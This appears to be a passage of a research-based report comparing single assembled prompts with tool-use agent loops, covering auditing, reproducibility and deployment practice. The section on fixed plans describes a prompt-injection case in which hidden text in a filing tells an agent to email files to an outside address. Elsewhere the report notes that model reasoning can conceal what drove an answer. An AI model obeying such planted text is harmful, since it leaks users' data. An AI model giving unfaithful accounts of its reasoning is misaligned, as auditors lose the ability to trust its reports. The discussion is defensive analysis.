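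If the model writes a short program that calls the tools, the results can stay in the program's variables, and only what the program prints reaches the model. In the Calder run, a program could search the 11,000-token Item 7 for the word "margin" and print two sentences. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, a guide to this feature in Claude, reports that the feature reduces token use and improves performance on two web research benchmarks.

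*Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harness that works this way and tests it on 250 questions about the files of a fictional law firm. With Qwen3.8-27B, its answers met every grading criterion on 35.2% of the questions, compared with 21.6% for an ordinary agent using the same model in an earlier evaluation. The evaluation procedures differed, and the new harness also managed the conversation history differently, so the code may account for only part of the gain.

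*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, but only of call formats. Fourteen models made the same calls in the usual structured format and as Python code. Eleven did at least as well with code, and GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 72.2% to 82.8%. The other three, all older OpenAI models, lost 20 to 27 points because they wrote the symbol for a line break where the program needed an actual one. The tools were dummies that only returned their inputs, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of keeping long results out of the context.

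Filtering in code can also lose evidence. A program that prints only sentences containing "margin" would drop a separate sentence about a plant closure, and nothing in the model's input would show the omission. The chemistry experiments showed a related risk, since some models answered less accurately when the simulator's report stayed in a file.

### A long input as a variable

The user's input can stay outside the context too. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long input as a variable in a Python session and initially tell the model little more than the input's length and how it begins. The model writes code that can search the text, split it up and send pieces to further model calls. They compared this with putting the text directly into GPT-5's prompt. They also ran OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in its prompt and in a file. The table gives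 scores out of 100.

| Design, using GPT-5 | Code questions (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Questions over 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Text in a variable, no further model calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Text in a variable, model calls on pieces | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
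| OpenCode, text in the prompt | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |

Some or all of the inputs in the first two columns were too long for GPT-5's context window, so the low scores there partly reflect text the model never received. The OOLONG inputs fit. These tasks require the model to classify nearly every line of the input and combine the results, or to compare nearly every pair of lines. On OOLONG, the variable helped only when the code could also send pieces of the input to other model calls.

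In the OpenCode rows, moving the OOLONG text from the prompt to a file raised the same agent's score by 20 points with GPT-5 but lowered it from 36 to 24 with Qwen3-Coder. Zhang and colleagues also found that keeping the text in a variable gave a consistent advantage only above about 16,000 tokens, roughly the length of the assembled Calder prompt.

Costs were less predictable. On OOLONG, the design that calls a model on pieces of the input averaged $0.43 per question, compared with $0.14 for the plain prompt, and a few runs cost far more than the average. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, found that the method helped with complex reasoning but hurt accuracy on simple lookups. Letting the model calls make further calls also hurt, and running time rose in one case from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. With GPT-5, however, these nested calls raised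 the OOLONG-Pairs score from 58 to as much as 76.

### Notes loaded before the run

Many coding agents start each run with a file of instructions about the project, often named AGENTS.md, which acts as a small pre-assembled prompt at the start of a loop. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 438 software tasks. Model-written files lowered success rates by 0.5 points on one benchmark and 2 points on the other, though neither drop was significant, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Files written by the projects' developers raised success rates by 2.4 points, which was also not significant, but they did significantly better than the model-written files.

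The agents did follow the files. They used one installation tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the higher cost. But descriptions of the project's layout didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner, presumably because they could already find those files by searching.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared giving agents no notes, notes always in the prompt, and notes they could open when needed. In that order, Claude Code solved 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of tasks, and Codex solved 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. The study could easily have missed a real effect, because it tested Claude Code on only 15 tasks and Codex on 17. Khatri estimates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. The notes may still have saved time on one project, where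 they warned that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with it in the prompt.

Notes can help much more when they contain something the agent can't easily discover. In Patel and colleagues' tests of data agents, GPT-5.6 Sol studied 12 sample questions about business databases and wrote notes for later runs. Notes written to improve accuracy took up 2.5 kilobytes and raised accuracy on other questions by 19 points. Notes describing the databases' structure took up 162 kilobytes and reduced the time spent exploring, but accuracy fell slightly.

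On the law-firm questions, Zhu and colleagues also found that a map of the data reduced exploration, while lessons from similar questions improved the answers. Notes made from the firm's files, including a guide to where documents are, cut turns and input tokens by a fifth to a quarter but barely changed accuracy. After agents revised the notes using feedback on 150 training questions, answers with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash met every criterion on 55% of 100 other questions, up from 33%. The revised notes included advice on judging evidence, such as treating a clause headed "Exclusivity" as a possible no-shop clause.

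### Fixed plans and untrusted text

Web pages, emails and documents can contain text written to look like an instruction to the model. In an open loop, that text can influence every later tool call. Suppose the agent answering the Calder question can also send email, and one of the documents it reads contains a hidden instruction to forward its files to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, the harness will send the files.

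The hidden sentence can't trigger an email if the model commits to a plan before it reads any outside text, the plan contains no email step, and the harness runs only planned steps. It could still distort the final answer or change an input that a planned step takes from the document. For example, if the plan is to email the answer to the contact listed in the filing, the hidden sentence could supply a false contact. The protection is therefore stronger when the user supplies sensitive inputs such as recipients. A single prompt without tools limits the damage further, because hostile text can affect only the answer.

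The other designs offer this protection to different degrees. In a static workflow, hostile text may push the model into the wrong branch, but only one that the developer wrote. Running tool calls in code protects the plan only until the program prints outside text and the model reads it before writing the next program. Project notes add another risk if outsiders can edit them, because the agent reads them as instructions.

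The drawback is that the agent can't respond to what it finds. Xu and colleagues give the example of an ALFWorld task to put a vase in a safe. A planner that can't look around first has to list every drawer, shelf and cabinet where a vase might be. A developer can recover some flexibility by letting the model add steps during the run, but limiting those steps to tools that read from approved sources. The agent could then follow an unexpected reference to Note 14, but a sentence hidden in the filing still couldn't make it send an email.

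## What each approach leaves for an auditor

Suppose an analyst lost money by relying on the answer about Calder Pumps that named steel costs but not the plant closure. Whatever the system's design, an auditor working out how it reached that answer would need to establish what the model received, what it used, whether anyone can repeat the run, and who chose the evidence.

| Question | Assembled prompt | Tool-use loop |
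|---|---|---|
| What did the model receive? | The saved prompt contains all of it | The trace contains it, if the harness kept every tool result in full |
| What did it use? | The auditor can remove one item and run the prompt again | Removing an item may also change the later tool calls |
| Can anyone repeat the run? | Yes, with the same model version, though the output may differ | Only with stored tool results, and the model may make different calls |
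| Who chose the evidence? | The assembly step, whose reasons the prompt doesn't contain | The model, whose searches are in the trace, and the search software |

### What the model received

The Calder prompt is about 15,000 tokens long. An auditor could read it in about an hour, notice that Item 7 refers to Note 14, and confirm by searching that the note isn't in the prompt. A prompt containing the whole filing would take far longer to read, but the auditor could still search it.

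The four tool results in the Calder loop also add up to about 15,000 tokens, but real traces are often much longer. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of failed runs by search agents, the average trace had 73 messages and 65,100 tokens. The annotators had a language model flag suspicious passages first, because reading every trace in full would have taken too long. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators each checked 20 runs of about 155 actions and 286 claims each. One pass through all 20 took 25 to 50 hours, or 75 to 150 minutes per run.

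Without a trace, though, even the developers may be unable to explain a failure. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) retells a case from Anthropic. Users complained that Claude's Research feature missed readily available information, and the engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was poor queries, a bad choice of sources or failing tools. They could locate the failures only after adding tracing.

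A trace can also look complete when tool calls are missing from it. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) recorded 48 agent runs on small accounting tasks, then deleted either the first tool call or all tool calls from the records. The damaged records of repeated runs still agreed perfectly with one another, and every one passed a format check. A check for the tools each task required caught only half of the damaged records, because the tasks in the other half required no tools. Comparison with a second record, kept by the software that ran the calls, caught all of them.

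Ordinary bugs can do similar damage. The logs in *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) show a sampling temperature of zero for requests to Claude that had not set a temperature. The logging software also replaced some tool results with empty lists. When it couldn't find a valid decision in the model's reply, it entered a default one, which the log doesn't distinguish from a real decision.

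### What the model used

With the assembled prompt, the auditor can delete one item, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. If the answer no longer mentions steel after the auditor deletes the sentence about steel costs, the model was probably relying on that sentence. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. For example, if the auditor deletes the income statement, the model could still report a fall in the margin because Item 7 also states it, even if the model had originally calculated the fall from the income statement. The auditor also needs several runs of each version to separate the effect of the deletion from random variation.

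In a loop, deleting one result can change everything that follows. If the harness withholds Item 7, the model may look for the same information elsewhere. Few tools can be rerun as reliably as the simulator in the chemistry study.

Another test is to change a value instead of deleting it. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) has 750 tasks in which a tool returns a figure that contradicts what a model is likely to remember, and 250 control tasks that need no tool. The tasks cover finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. A rule-based program and two language models labeled each run by majority vote. The table gives results for six of the 19 models, in percent.

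| Model | Used the result correctly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Invented extra data | Called a tool when none was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
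| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

Grok-4.3 had the best score of all 19 models. Most of its failures, like those of the other leading models, came from skipping a tool, which an auditor can see at once in the trace. An ignored result is harder to spot, because the trace contains the right call and the right figure, and only the answer is wrong. Llama-3.1-8B ignored the result in 38% of the runs that called the tool.

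Soni could detect ignored results because the tool's figure differed from the one the model remembered. When the two agree, an auditor can't tell from the trace which one the model used. The tasks were also easy, with a single question and little to search through, so the rates may not apply to long runs. Rejecting a surprising figure can also be reasonable, although the benchmark counts it as a failure.

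An auditor could try the same test on Calder by changing its 2025 operating income from 275 to 250. If the model used the figure, it should report a margin of 10.0% instead of 11.0%. In the assembled prompt, this means editing the income statement and any other passage that gives the number. In a loop, the harness would have to change the number in every tool result that might contain it.

### Linking claims to evidence

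A developer can make this work easier by having the agent record what supports each claim. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to do this while it analyzes data. In the Calder example, software would link the calculated margin to the two figures behind it. The model would attach the claim "the 2025 margin was 11.0%" to that result, then link this claim and the one for 2024 to the conclusion that the margin fell.

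For ReAct agents with nine different models, 59.5% to 78.5% of the claims in their answers could be traced to evidence the agent had left behind. The lowest share was for an agent using Qwen3-8B. The new agent, which has the same number of parameters (8 billion), reached 87.6%. It also had extra training, so the links may not explain the whole gain. The links don't guarantee that a claim is true. The model could still label the 2023 margin as the one for 2024, but the auditor would know where to look for the mistake.

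An auditor also has to check the agent's own notes against the source. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an agent that reviews scientific papers and logs its evidence as it reads. Two people checked 120 points from its reviews. The log entries it cited supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of those entries matched the paper. Some errors came from reading the wrong row or column of a table. For Calder, an auditor who compared the answer only with the agent's notes, and not with the filing, would miss a wrong-column error.

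### Written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer. Researchers have tested this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that favors one option. Models often switched to the hinted answer and justified it with reasoning that never mentioned the hint. This limits how far an auditor can rely on ReAct's readable thoughts, which Yao and colleagues presented as a way for people to follow what the model was doing.

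In both approaches, the same kind of model writes the explanation, and that explanation may not match what influenced the answer. After a single prompt, the model may cite steel costs when it was following a cue elsewhere in the text or something it learned in training. In a loop, an auditor can confirm from the trace that the model opened Item 7, but not why, even if the trace includes a thought such as "I should check for cost pressures". Many products, including Codex, show only a summary of the reasoning. An auditor can use written reasoning to decide what to test, but needs to rerun the model with changed evidence to find out what influenced the answer.

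### A month of trading decisions

*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had five models trade cryptocurrencies and US shares with simulated money from 13 April to 13 May 2026. Each model ran in a ReAct loop and made decisions every four hours. The researchers kept complete traces and compared each model's returns with the quality of its work.

In a version with a large choice of tools, the share of valid tool calls ranged from 0.666 for Grok-4.20 to 0.998 for GPT-5.4, so about a third of Grok's calls failed. A Qwen model also graded 170 traces for each of four trading models on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores for gathering enough information were 0.809 to 0.911, but scores for efficiency were only 0.581 to 0.731. The agents usually found what they needed but made redundant calls, which an auditor also has to read. Qwen3-Max received the highest efficiency score, so some caution about the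 ranking is reasonable given that the grader was also a Qwen model.

In another version, the models had to follow trading rules and explain how they had checked them. A program tested whether each decision obeyed the strict rules. A language model scored the explanations for auditability, based on whether they identified the relevant rules and handled conflicts between them.

| Model | Return | Strict rules obeyed | Rule auditability |
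|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +5.8% | 0.877 | 0.623 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.7% | 0.682 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-Max | +4.4% | 0.613 | 0.511 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.5% | 0.888 | 0.882 |
| Grok-4.20 | +3.1% | 0.834 | 0.775 |

Models with better procedures did not consistently earn higher returns. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same, although DeepSeek obeyed the rules far more often. Gemini had the best scores for both obeying and explaining the rules, but one of the lowest returns. In the version with many tools, Grok had the highest return and the lowest score for tool use. Pairs of models in that version swapped places in the return ranking 21 times over the month, while the tool-use ranking didn't change. A month of returns from five models depends heavily on luck, so these results are good evidence against judging an agent by its profits, but they can't show whether better procedures increase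 returns in the long run.

The DeepSeek traces also show that a model can obey a rule without explaining how. Many of DeepSeek's compliant trades came with little stated rule checking, and some of its reasoning started from a wrong account of what it owned. An auditor who looked only at the trades would have approved them. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max often broke a limit on how much they could hold in one asset because they added up existing holdings, new orders and price changes incorrectly. Zhao and colleagues could identify this cause only because they had the traces.

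### Finding the faulty step

When a single prompt fails, the auditor can first check whether it contained the necessary evidence. If the evidence was missing, the assembly step was at fault. Otherwise, the model misused the evidence. In a loop, the error can be in any of dozens of steps, and later steps may build on it.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed agent runs averaging 156 steps. Annotators had to find the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. A later check corrected the budget for food and activities but not the hotel figure. Half of the runs continued for at least 48 steps after the decisive error.

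People often disagreed about where that error was. Two annotators reviewing the same run named the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of their answers were more than 20 steps apart. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts working independently agreed more closely, scoring 0.64 for the faulty step and 0.72 for the responsible component on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

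Models did worse at matching the final labels in *LongRCA Bench*, which experts settled after reviewing disagreements. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the exact step in 7.6% of runs when given the whole log in one prompt. The best method reached 24.1% with the same model. It summarized the log in segments, selected suspicious steps, and compared their original text with earlier instructions to find where the error began. On a subset of 200 runs, the whole-log prompt scored 17.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the best method reached 30.0% with that model and 31.5% with Kimi K3. Annotators disagreed so often that a perfect score may not be realistic, but these methods are still too weak to replace a person.

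High scores elsewhere can be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step as the point of failure was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. Most of the agents had given up too early, and the labels placed such failures at the step where the agent stopped. The researchers then checked whether any step had made success impossible, so that even the correct actions could no longer produce the required database state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step, and on these, always naming the last step did little better than guessing.

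In the Calder case, if the model stops without opening Note 14, every search and figure in the trace is still correct. The auditor has to notice that a step is missing, which requires knowing what a complete answer would have needed.

Deciding whether a run failed at all can be difficult too. When Naagarajan and Streif asked a Mistral model to judge their customer-service runs, it labeled 99% of them failures, and its confidence scores did no better than chance at separating failures from successes. A measure based on the agent's internal states ranked a failed run above a successful one 79% of the time, compared with 64% for transcript length. An auditor can use this measure only with access to the model's internals, which companies that sell closed models generally don't provide.

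### Repeating the run

Identical prompts can produce different outputs even at temperature zero, when the model always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process requests from several users in batches, and the batch size can change the order of additions inside the model, so one user's result can depend on how busy the server is.

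The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. In a test with a Qwen3 model at temperature zero, 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the calculations, all 1,000 responses were identical. The change slowed a test with a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42.

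Most users of commercial models can't make that change themselves. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that at temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini's output differed about a quarter of the time and Llama 3.1 8B's less than a tenth of the time. Both are older models, and differently worded outputs can still contain the same answer.

In a loop, such differences can also change what the model reads next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents 60,000 times on SWE-bench Verified. Runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Benchmark scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs with identical settings, and setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of problems in an average run. Over five runs, it solved 52.9% at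 least once and 15.5% every time.

Financial agents can repeat a decision without repeating the steps that led to it. For *DFAH-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each handled 100 invented cases three times in July 2026, half of them alerts about suspicious transactions and half errors in financial data. The table gives the average share of runs that matched the most common result for that case, excluding a few cases with invalid records. The lowest possible value is 33%, when all three runs differ.

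| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names and order of the tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Some of these differences are harmless, such as a reworded note to a colleague, but others change the evidence. In one case, Claude used the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and always decided to escalate. But its search of past repairs returned nothing in one run and a record of 50 similar cases in the other two. An auditor who compared only the decisions or the tool names would have missed this difference.

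Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* found a similar gap with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which made the same decision in all three runs on 84% of data-error cases but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. The study also tested Granite 3.3, which answered without tools and gave the same decision in all eight runs on all 50 transaction alerts. This is weak evidence that single prompts are more repeatable, because Qwen 2.5 7B used tools and was just as consistent on the same alerts. The default decisions in the logs may also have made some models look more consistent than they were.

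Fixing the steps seems to make runs more consistent. In a separate test for *DFAH-Bench*, two small models had to use the same four tools on every case. Their decisions, final texts and tool calls were identical across eight runs in all 99 usable groups. The tasks and models differed from those in the main comparison, so the fixed steps may not be the only reason for this consistency.

An auditor who wants to repeat a loop must also choose between live and stored data. In a live rerun, the tools search again, and the results may have changed. Calder's 2025 filing will stay the same, but once the search index includes the 2026 filing, a question about "last year" may lead to a different document. With stored results, the evidence stays fixed, but the model may make a call that has no stored result because the original run never made it. The auditor needs a rule for such calls, such as stopping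 the rerun and recording where it diverged. Both approaches need the original model version, which the provider may have withdrawn.

### Who chose the evidence

An auditor can see from the Calder prompt that Note 14 is missing, but not why. Perhaps a developer's rule always left out the notes, search software ranked this one too low, or someone removed it because it was embarrassing. To find out, the auditor needs records that the finished prompt doesn't contain: the version of the assembly code that ran, the search query, the ranking of the passages and any manual changes.

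A loop leaves a better record of the search. The auditor can see which queries the model wrote, which documents it opened, when it stopped and whether it ever looked for Note 14. But most traces don't include the documents that the search software ranked below the cutoff, and they may not show the limits set by the developer's choice of tools.

Responsibility is often clearer when a fixed rule determines what goes into the prompt, because a person wrote the rule and can explain or correct it. When the model chooses what to read in a tool-use loop, an auditor can establish what it did but can't rely on its explanation of why. A developer can change the instructions or tools, but only repeated runs will show whether the change worked.

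### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists three uses for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after release, and helping organizations oversee the operation of the systems they use.

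These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. From those dates, organizations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months.

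Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, not on whether it runs in a loop. A system that assesses a person's creditworthiness generally qualifies, while one that answers questions about Calder's margin normally would not.

Neither approach meets the logging duty by default. A developer can send an assembled prompt, display the answer and save nothing. A harness keeps a history during the run but may shorten it along the way, as Codex and the Microsoft system do, or discard it afterwards. A loop's tool calls produce more events to record, but logging software is still needed to save them permanently.

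The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act also gives no specific guidance on which data to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors aren't enough when people and AI systems share high-risk work, because failures can also come from unclear roles or poor human oversight. This is one interpretation of the law, not a ruling, but it identifies a real gap. A perfect trace of the Calder run would not show whether the analyst read the filing, questioned the answer or just passed it on.

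## What deployed systems do, and whether fixed-prompt baselines represent it

Researchers often compare a tool-use loop with a fixed-prompt baseline, which uses one unchanging prompt and no tools. If the baseline resembles what companies commonly run, the loop's lead over it shows roughly what a company would gain by switching.

### What teams with deployed agents report

The most detailed evidence comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. From April to November 2025, they surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed systems. They analyzed the 86 survey responses that described a system in production or in a pilot.

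In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One system, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. The model decides how to complete each task, but it can't change the sequence. Only one of the 20 systems explored freely, in a sandbox with automated checks on its work.

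Kumar and colleagues cite this study as showing that deployed agents usually follow a hand-coded static workflow instead of a ReAct loop. That is slightly too strong, because the 16 structured systems include single agents that retrieve information through tool calls, which means some run small loops inside a fixed outline.

In the survey, 68% of the systems described took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Pan and colleagues present this as further evidence of static workflows, but an open loop can also stop within ten steps. The figures show that people intervene often, and the interviews are better evidence that the workflows are static.

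About 52% of deployed agents had prompts under 500 tokens, although a few exceeded 10,000, mainly in systems for outside customers that needed many safety rules. A 500-token prompt could hold Calder's income statement but not nearly all of Item 7. These figures probably cover only the standing instructions and leave out data that software adds during a run, so the survey can't show how much data these systems give the model before it starts.

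### Why teams keep their systems simple

The main reason is reliability, which the interviewed teams found hard to measure. Fifteen of the 20 had no set of test questions with known answers. Mistakes can also surface late, as when the developers of an insurance agent learn of an error only after a patient's approval is delayed or someone loses money. Teams therefore limit what the agent can do and have a person check the result. Of the survey respondents who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on human review.

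Long loops can raise costs, but the interviewed teams described the price of running models as negligible compared with the pay of the doctors or engineers whose time the agents save. Most respondents (66%) also accepted response times of minutes or longer. Teams limited the number of steps because tasks were complex, plans varied between runs and, in some cases, users were waiting.

Everyone in the sample builds agents, so it can't show how many companies need only a single prompt. The researchers recruited people through their own networks, an online course and events about agents, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They looked for successful deployments, which leaves out systems that companies abandoned. Questions were optional, so only 60 people answered the one about steps and 31 the one about evaluation. All the answers are self-reported, and Pan and colleagues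 advise against reading the percentages as fixed measures of how common a practice is.

*Building an internal agent*, by Will Larson of the credit card company Imprint, describes a small example of the same preference for control. Engineers there post pull requests (proposed code changes) in a chat channel for colleagues to review. Larson had a model read the last ten messages, look up each request and add a "merged" symbol to those that needed no further review. The model used its tools well, but it sometimes marked requests that were still open, and reviewers then ignored those requests. Larson moved the job to a Python script that has the same tools and can still call a model where that helps.

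This is one task at one company, and Larson gives no error rate. The task also suited code unusually well, because a program can read a pull request's status from a field. New workflows at Imprint still start with the model in control, and engineers rewrite only those that prove unreliable or slow. Even so, the example is relevant to the choice of baseline, because code replaced the loop here and a fixed-prompt baseline doesn't represent that option.

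Anthropic's advice to developers supports more than one design. In December 2024, the company recommended starting with the simplest design that works, and said that a single call with retrieval and examples is usually enough for many applications. In September 2025, it described agents that keep only references, such as file paths, and load the contents when needed. It also suggested that mixing preloaded and fetched material might suit legal and financial work, where the content changes less. The Calder question fits that description. This guidance reflects Anthropic's experience with its own products and customers. Anthropic earns more when developers use more tokens, but its advice to keep designs simple runs against that interest.

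Research prototypes also tend to assemble the context for the model. *Working Through Representation* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compares 61 systems in which people and models work together on canvases, outlines and similar layouts. The systems come from 58 papers published between 2022 and August 2026. Software commonly gathered the context for each model call. CoMAP, for example, takes the item that the user selected and adds its immediate neighbors. Fewer systems let the model see a result and then decide what to look for next.

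Chen and colleagues chose systems in a way that favors this result. They included a system only if people could select or revise material that a later model action used, which already implies some assembly. They also searched mainly human-computer interaction conferences, so the pattern may not hold for commercial products.

Many deployed agents therefore seem to fall between a single prompt and an open loop, with fixed steps, some tool calls and a person who checks the result. None of these sources counts the applications that use only a single prompt.

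### Which arm researchers treat as normal

Few papers state that their one-prompt arm represents common practice. More often they imply it with a label. Suresh and colleagues, for example, call a fixed prompt with retrieved passages "traditional RAG".

*InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an explicit claim about usual practice, but that practice is writing code. The paper says that data-analysis agents typically generate a program and run it on the data, partly because the data can then stay on its owner's computers. Its baseline works this way. The paper warns that such programs could leak or corrupt sensitive data, so it tests the model with access only to a set of 100 vetted tools. On hard questions, gpt-oss-120b answered 94.0% correctly with code and 69.6% with the tools.

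The reference arm had an advantage. K and colleagues created the answer key by having five models each write a program for every question. They kept a question only if at least four of the programs gave an answer and all the answers agreed. This removed nearly half of the hard questions, probably including many that are difficult to solve with code. Their evidence for the practice consists of earlier research papers, which are a better guide to what researchers build than to what analysts do.

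In *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), 21 models managed simulated portfolios for 50 trading days, in US shares and on Polymarket, where people bet on events. The paper describes its agent as a ReAct system with tools and memory, but the model's only input for each decision is a pre-assembled prompt. Software fills the prompt with recent prices, news and the model's past allocations, and the model replies with the percentage to allocate to each asset. It can't request any other information.

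Alpha Arena, a trading contest between six models, also supplies the market data. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model receives a condensed set of prices, trading volumes and technical indicators. The organizers experimented extensively to find a selection that was informative without taking up too much of the context.

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *AI-Trader*. Each model starts with its holdings, current prices and a list of tools, and has to find everything else itself. They criticize earlier agent tests for relying on fixed prompts and predefined workflows, which they consider unsuitable for live markets.

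The two designs can give models different evidence about the same event. On 10 October 2025, the Nasdaq index fell by more than 3%. In the AI-Trader test, DeepSeek-V3.1 searched the news, found a post by President Trump that day about "massive tariffs" on Chinese goods, and cut technology shares from about 99% of its portfolio to 70%. The LiveTradeBench rules limit news to the three days before each trading day, so its models would not have seen the post in time. All 21 lost money that day. Searching doesn't always help. Fan and colleagues also describe an agent that bought shares because of misleading news.

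Some tests use a loop as their baseline because the tasks require one. *DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) contains 450 data-analysis tasks from the payments company Adyen. Its standard baseline is a ReAct-style agent that can run Python and take up to ten steps. The hard tasks, 84% of the total, are designed so that a single run of code can't answer them, and the best model solved 14.55% of them in early 2025. The trading test LiveMACE also uses a ReAct loop as its reference condition.

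### From a baseline to a claim about practice

Suppose a study finds that a loop answers 20% more of all questions about company filings correctly than a fixed prompt does. It concludes that financial analysts would gain 20 percentage points by switching to a loop. The conclusion depends on six assumptions:

1. Analysts commonly use a single prompt for such questions.
2. The baseline prompt resembles the ones they use.
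3. The researchers tuned it about as well as an analyst would.
4. Both arms could obtain the same evidence.
5. Both arms had comparable budgets.
6. Analysts still work this way.

The available studies offer little support for the idea that a single prompt is the usual practice. Most of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues describe involve several steps, and Jin and colleagues call the loop of thoughts, actions and observations the prevailing framework. The best defense of the idea is that both studies were about agents. An analyst who pastes Item 7 into a chatbot and asks about the margin is using a single prompt but would not appear in a survey of agent developers. This shows only that single prompts could be common, and it would take usage logs or a survey of analysts to establish that they are.

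Even if many people use single prompts, the baseline may look nothing like theirs. In the single-prompt arm of Jin and colleagues' data-analysis tests, software converted the attached files to text, cut each file to 20,000 characters and the total to 60,000 (at most about 15,000 tokens), and asked the model for an answer. The model could not run code. In the ReAct arm, it could run Python up to 30 times on the original files. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the single prompt and the second is for the loop.

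| Model | InfiAgent-DABench (%) | DSBench (%) | TableBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19.5 / 80.9 | 14.7 / 44.5 | 66.6 / 67.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.3 / 86.8 | 25.8 / 44.8 | 72.6 / 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.6 / 89.5 | 30.7 / 53.1 | 74.0 / 74.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.6 / 84.8 | 29.8 / 56.4 | 70.0 / 67.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26.5 / 83.7 | 26.7 / 47.2 | 69.4 / 63.5 |

On InfiAgent-DABench, which asks for statistics about a data file, the loop beat the single prompt by 53 to 62 points. It led by 19 to 30 points on DSBench, where tables can have tens of thousands of rows, far more than the prompt could hold. On TableBench, which asks questions about a single table, the single prompt did better with three of the five models and was within about a point of the loop with the other two. The loop's large leads therefore come from tasks where the prompt left out data or the model had to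 calculate statistics without tools.

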